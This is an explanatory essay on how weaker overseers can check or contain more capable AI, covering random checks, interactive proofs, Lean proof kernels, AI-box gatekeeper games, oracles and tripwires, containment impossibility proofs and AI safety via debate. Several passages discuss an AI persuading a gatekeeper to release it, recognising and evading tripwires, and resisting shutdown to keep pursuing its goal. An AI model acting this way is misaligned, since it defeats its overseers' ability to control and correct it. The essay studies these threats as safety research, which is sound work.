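Anyone can check by hand that the formula sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0). Checking that the determinant is always −2 takes some calculus, but it doesn't require understanding how the model found the formula. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* adds that the conjecture is still open for lists of two numbers.

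### Random checks

For some problems, a verifier can save work by accepting a tiny chance of error. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes n multiplications for each of the n^2 entries in the product, or n^3 in total.

Suppose someone claims that AB = C. The verifier tosses a coin n times to make a list r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree.

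For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the claimed product has 51 instead of 50.

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Does the check catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

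Each round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for the jth digit last. In the row containing d, the other digits have already determined some difference s between the two sides. The final difference is s if the last digit is 0 and s + d if it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one result of the last toss exposes the error.

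Twenty independent rounds therefore miss an error with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million. Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes 3n^2 multiplications of numbers. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

The bound covers every wrong matrix, including one that a brilliant opponent designed to pass, as long as the opponent commits to it before the verifier tosses the coins. The verifier can also lower the failure rate by running more rounds, and ten more bring it below one in a billion. The owner of a wall or a fence can rarely gain that much reliability with so little extra work.

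Better solvers don't weaken this check. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists an AI result from October 2026 that multiplies matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps. For very large matrices, multiplying then takes almost as few steps as checking, but a wrong product is just as likely to fail a round as it was in 1977.

### Questioning a prover of unlimited power

A completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a similarly short way to prove, for every large puzzle, that it has only one. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed a more flexible kind of proof in which the verifier can ask the prover questions.

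Suppose a wine taster says two wines are different, but her host can't taste the difference. He pours one of them at random, out of her sight, and asks her which it is. If the wines were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the host has good reason to believe her, although he still can't taste any difference.

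In an interactive proof, the verifier has polynomial time and a source of random numbers, while the prover can have unlimited computing power. If the statement is true, an honest prover must convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover may convince the verifier with probability above 1/3. Repeating the process enough times and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

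In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both sides played perfectly. So a poor Hex player with a computer could, in principle, check a perfect player's claim that Black is winning, even without understanding the strategy.

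Shamir built on the sum-check protocol, which can prove how many solutions a problem has. For example, the condition "x or y", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), has three solutions. The polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so adding up its values for all four combinations of x and y counts the solutions. A dishonest prover might claim there are four solutions. To keep the numbers small, both parties replace every number by its remainder after division by 101.

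First, the verifier asks for the polynomial s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support the false total, the prover has to send a different polynomial whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 15 there, but g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 7 + 1 = 8, so the prover has lied. The verifier accepts only straight lines, because x never appears in g above the first power. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so for any false line the prover sends, the verifier would miss the lie at no more than one of the 101 possible numbers.

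With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four values itself. With 50 variables there are 2^50 combinations, more than a thousand trillion, but the protocol needs only 50 rounds. In each round, the verifier replaces one variable with a random number, and the prover has to defend a claim about the polynomial that remains. A prover that starts with a false total must keep defending false claims, unless it gets lucky, until no variables are left. The verifier can then calculate the answer directly. If the two sides use a prime above 2^60 instead of 101, and no variable appears to a power above 10, the verifier accepts a false total with probability below 50 × 10/2^60, which is less than one in a thousand trillion.

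This works however intelligent the prover is, but only if the prover cannot predict the random numbers or interfere with the verifier. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would pick 7 could send a false line that gives the right value at 7.

The verifier also has to know exactly what it is checking. In the sum-check protocol, it must be able to write the problem as a polynomial. Computational Complexity reports that Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed a black box, a component that answers questions without revealing how, for which this kind of checking fails. A quantum computer with access to the box can solve a problem that no interactive proof can verify, although interactive proofs can verify everything a quantum computer can solve efficiently without such a box.

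The theorem assumes an honest prover with unlimited computing power. With 50 variables, a prover who knows no shortcut has to add up about a thousand trillion terms, and with a few hundred variables no physical machine could finish the sum. A real AI system has limited computing power, so it may be right about something and still be unable to answer the verifier's questions. This is one of the difficulties for AI debate, which extends interactive proofs to two competing provers.

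### Proofs that a small program can check

A mathematical proof that spells out every step is also easier to check than to find. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) points out that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a formal proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one.

Mathematicians rarely spell out every step, and checking each other's work takes expertise and patience. Fortnow admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field. He writes that one sometimes has to trust the authors and whoever else has hopefully read the paper.

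Proof assistants such as Lean need much less trust. A user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, if the kernel has accepted A and "A implies B", it will accept B. Large and unreliable programs, including AI models, can suggest the steps, because the kernel rejects any that don't follow. The kernel plays the same role as a reference monitor, and it too must be small enough for people to check.

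In the autumn of 2026 this became the main way of dealing with the large volume of AI mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

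Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set each of n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm grows like n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any such c. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

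Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, didn't judge the proof either. He checked the formal statement, which needed a human reader, and found that it correctly expressed the intended result for the weaker bound. The kernel could then check the proof against that statement.

The refutation also affects the case for P ≠ NP. Researchers had trusted the hypothesis largely because decades of work had produced no faster method, and half of the case for P ≠ NP is the same kind of evidence. But the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial time. Szeider calculated that it amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

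In November OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that the number of edges one must walk along to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another is never more than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it. Huiberts hadn't looked at the proof when she wrote *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, but she believed the result because it had a Lean certificate.

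Nobody could check this counterexample by inspection, the way one can check Alpöge's three formulas. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No one could ever write the counterexample down, but the proof that it exists is short enough for a researcher to check with a kernel on an ordinary computer.

People can still check AI proofs themselves. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, worked through an earlier OpenAI result and published a short version that they had verified. They gained an understanding that a kernel can't provide, but checking hundreds of results at once this way would need far more experts than are available.

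### What the kernel leaves unchecked

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not be what anyone meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone formalizes it but forgets to exclude zero, the formal statement is false, since 0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3. An AI told to settle the question could then disprove "Fermat's Last Theorem" in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has the same limitation, because its proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

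When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, but the reader also has to check every definition it uses. In *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), mathematicians wrote and audited the target statements for 341 test problems, and AI agents had to supply the proofs, along with any missing definitions and intermediate results. This division of labour is sensible as long as the target statement doesn't depend on a definition that only the AI has examined.

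Even obvious facts can be hard to formalize. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example about combining strings of bits. The fact was so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of an earlier written proof, but it was very complicated to prove in Lean. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used to illustrate the difficulty, and he suggested that readers might ignore the whole post. AI is taking over much of this labour, though people still have to decide whether the statements express what they meant.

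The kernel may also have a flaw that makes it accept a proof of a false statement. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, another proof assistant. A more capable prover is more likely to find such a bug, just as a more capable program is more likely to find a hole in a reference monitor. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel helps a great deal, because a false proof would have to get past both.

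A larger problem is that most of what people want has no formal statement. No kernel can check whether a medical treatment is humane or a research question is worth asking. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is partly because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

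Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have since appeared. Still, the agents' own AI reviewers also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision.

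For now, AI is furthest ahead of people where weak checkers work best. In open-ended research, experts can still recognise poor work, but they rely on their knowledge of the subject. The researchers who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. If an agent came to understand those questions better than they did, they would have no small set of rules for checking its work.

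## From 2002: arguments over boxing a superintelligence

People who can't check an AI's work might still "box" the AI, or isolate it, until they decide whether to trust it. The builders run the AI on sealed hardware and let it communicate only by exchanging text with a person called the gatekeeper. Most of the debate has been about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. Nobody had such a system to test, so both sides relied on role play, mathematics and comparisons with nature.

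### The gatekeeper games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought the human gatekeeper would be the weak point, because a superintelligence could persuade that person to release it. People told him they could keep refusing, so he offered to play the AI against them in a private online chat. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, although he would have received $10 for keeping the AI in the box. David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake.

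Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games. The gatekeeper must talk for an agreed minimum time, preferably at least two hours, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI's player can't offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more games, played for higher stakes after people offered him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing.

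Three wins in five games would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The opponents also weren't a random sample. At first Yudkowsky played only people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded, but he thought later opponents were mostly curious.

The rules also forbid both players from revealing what they said, because Yudkowsky didn't want readers to dismiss a result by insisting that the same argument wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also stops anyone from finding out whether the winning arguments would have worked on a trained guard, or only on someone who enjoys this kind of game. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

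Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* reports that the gatekeeper lost. Players choose whether to publish, so counting such reports would not give a reliable success rate.

The games refute the claim that no words could persuade a determined gatekeeper. If a human player can sometimes succeed, a more persuasive AI presumably could too. The games are much weaker evidence against a well-designed box, because the rules gave one person sole authority over release and barred that person from consulting anyone. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers.

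### Simulated worlds and oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers considered preventing the AI from talking to people at all. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) describes a talk in which he proposed creating AI inside a simulated world, where it could evolve while people watched from outside. It would be unable to act on the real world and, ideally, would have no reason to suspect that anything existed outside the simulation.

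By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful only if people can observe it, and whatever they observe can influence them. Information must not leak in either, because an AI that had read human writing could work out what would make its observers release it. Even the design of the simulated world might contain clues about its designers. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but that simulation could still let people safely observe earlier and weaker systems for a time. Developers have since gone against his advice by training their models on enormous amounts of human writing.

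In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a box that lets an AI act on the world only by answering questions. They called such an AI an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

How dangerous an oracle is depends on the questions it answers. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a guide to Bostrom's later book, points out that a pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. Nobody worries about its motives, partly because people can check its answers and partly because it can do nothing but arithmetic. An oracle that recommends an economic policy has much more influence, and its users may not discover a bad answer until they have acted on it.

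In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading guide, summarises the others. Incentives reward the AI for cooperating, as a salary rewards an employee. Stunting gives the AI slower hardware or less information. Tripwires are hidden tests that shut the AI down if it crosses some boundary.

Each method has a different weakness as the capability gap grows. Incentives work only while the AI needs something that people control. Stunting reduces the gap, but it may leave the AI too weak to be useful, and a strong AI may still infer a great deal from little information. A tripwire works only if the AI doesn't recognise it, so it becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at detecting tests.

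Bostrom regarded these as temporary measures. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that limits might help in the early stages, but that nobody should expect to keep a "super-intelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever". The reading guide adds that containing one AI doesn't stop a less careful developer from building an uncontained one. But it also suggests that a contained AI might do enough useful work to help people reach a safer position. If so, a box would be worth building even if it held for only a few years.

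### Six disturbances and two responses

Some people think a simple theorem, the law of requisite variety, rules out control by a weaker system. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It concerns a regulator meant to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances.

Suppose a room is the same temperature as the air outside unless a heater adds 5 degrees. There are six possible outside temperatures, and the thermostat has two responses, off and on.

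| Outside temperature | Room with heater off | Room with heater on | Thermostat's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 5° | On | 5° |
| 5° | 5° | 10° | Off | 5° |
| 10° | 10° | 15° | On | 15° |
| 15° | 15° | 20° | Off | 15° |
| 20° | 20° | 25° | On | 25° |
| 25° | 25° | 30° | Off | 25° |

The thermostat reduces six outcomes to three, and no thermostat could do better, however intelligent. With the heater off, each room temperature comes from only one outside temperature, and the same is true with it on. Any given room temperature can therefore cover at most two of the six cases, one for each response. In general, with r disturbances and c responses,

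number of different outcomes ≥ r/c

Ashby proved this for cases where each disturbance leads to a different outcome if the regulator's response stays the same. He also assumed that the regulator sees each disturbance before responding, so a slower or less well-informed one may do worse. The bound is only a minimum, and a regulator with enough responses can still fail if they are the wrong ones.

An AI that can think of more actions than its overseers can think of responses is like the weather in this example. If an AI could do this, its overseers could not hold the outcome constant, but they rarely need to. Ashby's regulator succeeds if every outcome it produces is acceptable, so a thermostat that produces three temperatures is good enough for someone who is comfortable at all three.

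The condition often fails, too. Suppose the owner insulates the room so well that, without heating, it settles at 10 degrees in the three coldest cases and 15 in the three warmest. The same heater can now keep it at 15 degrees all the time, without a better thermostat. Each temperature occurs three times in each column, and if outcomes can repeat up to k times, the minimum falls to r/(kc), here 6/(3 × 2) = 1.

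Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell reduces blows and bites to almost nothing, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to parry every thrust. The fencer's responses must be as varied as the opponent's attacks, while the tortoise needs hardly any variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that people often quote the law without the term for this passive blocking. Leaving it out wrongly implies that a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment using only two responses, moving randomly at a higher or a lower rate.

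A box protects its overseers by limiting what the system inside can tell them. If an oracle can answer only yes or no, each answer can take only two forms, however intelligent the oracle is. But 20 such answers can form more than a million different sequences, and a page of text can take far more forms than that. The potential harm also depends on the question, since one wrong yes about whether a new drug is safe could do more harm than a thousand wrong answers about chess.

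### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), makes the other well-known impossibility argument. Under their strict definition of containment, a controller must stop a program from acting whenever it would harm people, and allow it to act otherwise. The controller therefore has to predict harm, and they prove that no method can do this for every program.

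The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite of what was predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this halting problem to the problem of predicting harm:

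1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm, that always finishes and correctly says whether any program with any input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T halts on I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
4. If T halts, the new program reaches its second step and harms people. If T runs forever, it never gets there.
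5. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T halts on I. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.

A program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and do harm only if it finds one. The program is safe if the theorem is true and dangerous if it is false. To clear it, such a checker would have to settle whether the theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

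The proof is correct, but it has almost nothing to do with intelligence. The program in step 3 can be a few lines long and quite unintelligent. If the theorem showed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody could contain an ordinary program that sorts files. The theorem applies to a superintelligence because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that one could run any program on any input, but an ordinary laptop nearly meets that assumption too.

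They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and that practical confidence in those programs seems justified, but they doubt the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence. That may well be right, but the reason would be a superintelligence's abilities and motives, which the theorem does not cover.

A result about all programs also doesn't rule out solving many particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the busy beaver problem, the problem of finding how many marks a simple machine can write before it halts. No general method can solve it. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five working states had resisted every attempt to prove that they run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled whether each of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines halts, including those 40, and a proof assistant checked the result.

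### Refusing whatever the checker can't clear

The definition's strictness matters most in its second half, which requires the controller to allow every harmless program. Without that requirement, a controller could contain every program by refusing to run any of them. A checker between these two extremes spends a limited time looking for a proof that a program is safe, and refuses the program if it finds none. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it can refuse programs whose safety it hasn't settled. If its rules are sound and its definition of harm is right, it allows no harmful programs.

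But the checker must also reject infinitely many harmless programs. If it mistakenly rejected only a finite number, somebody could list them as exceptions in the checker, and it would then be the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

Whether this limitation is tolerable depends on which programs people want to run. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its kernel, but a verifier first tries to prove that each one will finish and will use only the memory it should. Until 2019 the verifier refused every program containing a loop, even if the loop would obviously end. Programmers found this annoying but still wrote many useful programs. The verifier has also had bugs that let unsafe programs through, so real checkers can fail in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

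Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence. They argue that safety can be proved only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change with the whole state of the world as its input. This is a serious objection, because nobody has written a formal definition of harm that would cover an epidemic policy, and a checker that required one would reject every policy.

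However, a barrier can block an action without predicting it. By the same kind of proof, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever try to delete a particular file, but a reference monitor protects the file by withholding permission to delete it. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a box from enforcing limits on actions it can block. It becomes relevant when someone has to decide which of the AI's proposals to carry out.

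### Does anything short of perfect control count?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI. He observes that researchers usually check whether a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, and that nobody has proved that controlling AI is possible. He accepts that people can control simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, where someone can verify every line. But he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects developers will eventually have to face it.

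Part of his argument is that control and safety conflict, because a system that uses more of its own judgement can be safer but leaves people with less control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally may stop in the middle of a motorway. A safer car waits for a hard shoulder, and one that understands people better drives on to a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet. A car that makes all the decisions might go to a gym instead, for the passenger's own good.

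This trade-off is real, but it doesn't show that every compromise is bad. Most passengers would let the car choose where to pull over, but would object if it took them to the gym when they had asked to go somewhere else. The choice is harder with a superior intelligence, because people may not be able to tell whether its judgement is good.

Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on his standard for safety. He thinks we can at best make AI safer, not perfectly safe, and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. None of the walls, cells or kernels that people rely on would meet this standard. He could reply that a single failure would be permanent, so any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to disaster.

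The risk need not be constant, though. If it were 1% a year for the first decade and then halved every ten years, the chance of never having a failure would be about 82%. The remaining 18% chance of permanent disaster would still be terrible, but much better than certainty. The difficult question is whether people could keep reducing the risk as the AI became more capable, and a proof that perfect control is impossible wouldn't settle that.

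### Gorillas and babies

Much of the public debate has relied on analogies instead of proofs. Bostrom compared humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and asked whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines.

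The comparison assumes that the machines will have goals that conflict with human needs, but not that they will be hostile. Most of the people who cleared the gorillas' forests wanted farmland or timber and had nothing against gorillas. When people's motives changed, they protected the gorillas, and as a result the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018.

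It also assumes that intelligence turns into power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable growth in power. A superintelligence might therefore have only as much power over people as an elephant has over mice. One unarmed human is no match for a gorilla. People came to dominate gorillas through numbers, cooperation and tools that improved over thousands of years, while gorillas, which breed slowly, had no time to evolve a defence. AI systems would have to gain similar advantages, though they might do so much faster, since software is easy to copy.

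Gorillas also never designed humans or decided what they would be allowed to do. Bostrom himself noted that people have the advantage of making the first move.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has often said that he knows of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. His example is a baby, who can make its mother get up several times a night because evolution has made its crying hard for her to bear. In 2025 he suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts.

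A mother has reasons to respond to her baby that an AI would lack by default. She passes on her genes only if some of her children survive, and this has shaped the behaviour of mammals for well over 100 million years. Developers don't have that long, although they can train and test an AI much faster than evolution could change a species. There are also billions of mothers, so the species survives even if some neglect their babies, but a single very powerful AI without the instinct could cause a disaster. A baby also has only narrow control over its mother, since it can demand milk but can't decide where they live.

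In Hinton's example, the mother could walk away from her baby but stays because of her own motivation, so the baby doesn't contain her. The example is therefore better evidence for alignment than for boxing. It is also less unusual than he suggests if parasites count, since some control the behavior of hosts far more complex than themselves.

### Is a wish to dominate part of intelligence?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the whole discussion confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this wish evolved in social animals that compete for status, and that an AI would have it only if somebody built it in. The most powerful people are not reliably the most intelligent, which gives the argument some support.

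In an online debate the same year, Russell replied to LeCun that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to acquire resources and avoid interference. LeCun answered that designers could add further objectives to prevent such behaviour and correct mistakes as they appeared.

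Russell is right that domination can cause trouble even if, as LeCun correctly says, it needn't be a goal in itself. Their remaining disagreement is about how much time people would have to correct mistakes and how many developers would be careful. LeCun's answer works if early mistakes are small enough for people to notice and survive, and if nearly every developer takes the same care. It works much less well if one badly designed system could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected it.

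### Cancer and the balance of nature

The body's control of cancer is a more hopeful comparison, but about one person in five still develops cancer in their lifetime. That failure rate would be alarming if each failure threatened everyone.

A tumour has no motives and can't plan. It also nearly always dies with its host, so the next tumour has to start from nothing, while the body's defences carry over from one generation to the next. An AI could reverse this advantage if one copy passed on what it had learned to the next. One cancer that does outlive its host is a facial tumour that Tasmanian devils spread by biting each other. Since the 1990s, it has killed most of the devils in many areas.

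A related argument is that conflicts in nature often settle into a balance that both sides can tolerate. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because infected rabbits that lived longer had more time to spread the virus. The rabbits were also evolving resistance.

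This balance depended on the virus needing living rabbits to spread, and on there being hundreds of millions of rabbits, which bred quickly enough to adapt. It preserved the species but did little for individual rabbits, since the most common of the milder strains still killed between 70% and 95% of ordinary rabbits. An AI that didn't need people would have no similar reason to become milder, and people breed far more slowly than rabbits.

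Examples from living species also make conflicts seem to end better than they do, because prey species that never reached a balance with their predators are usually extinct.

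## From 2018: weak judges and strong debaters

A box can limit what an AI does, but someone still has to decide whether to act on its answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI to help with that decision. Two equally strong models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person who may know much less than either model decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

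In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and another, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, rather than everything about both places.

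### Narrowing to one claim

Some debates end in a claim that almost anyone can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
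|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge now only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds. The judge would do one addition per round and check a single number at the end.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way if both debaters play optimally. Shamir had already shown that a single prover is enough for the same class, but his method needs a precise mathematical description of the problem. Competition between debaters removes that requirement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that debate can work even when some steps depend on human judgement, which nobody can write as a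 formula.

The judge may also need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find that step and three more to check it, one for its result and two for its inputs.

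The 2018 and 2026 results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and none of these proofs shows how well real models and judges would do. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that experiments would have to show whether this is true.

The paper's own experiment was small. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit in advance. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, which gave the honest one an advantage that honest people often lack in ordinary arguments.

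### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often give a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Such arguments became known as obfuscated arguments.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't reliably tell which. If he could do so at every stage of the debate, he could factor the number, which no published method can do on existing computers.

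The judge can't simply side with whoever says this, because a dishonest debater can say it about an honest argument too. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, so the honest and dishonest arguments look almost the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough power to verify.

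The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the model to write out its whole argument in steps that people could judge. An honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person might need to read only a few sentences of a long legal contract. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument may be far too long for the model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

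*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the second debater's task. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true rather than having to find a false one. Alice then has to pick a claim for which his estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice offers four claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 in the three cases where the claim is true and loses 0.75 in the one where it is false, so on average she gains nothing from an error she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities without much more computing power than Alice has, provided she offers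 only a few claims at a time. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

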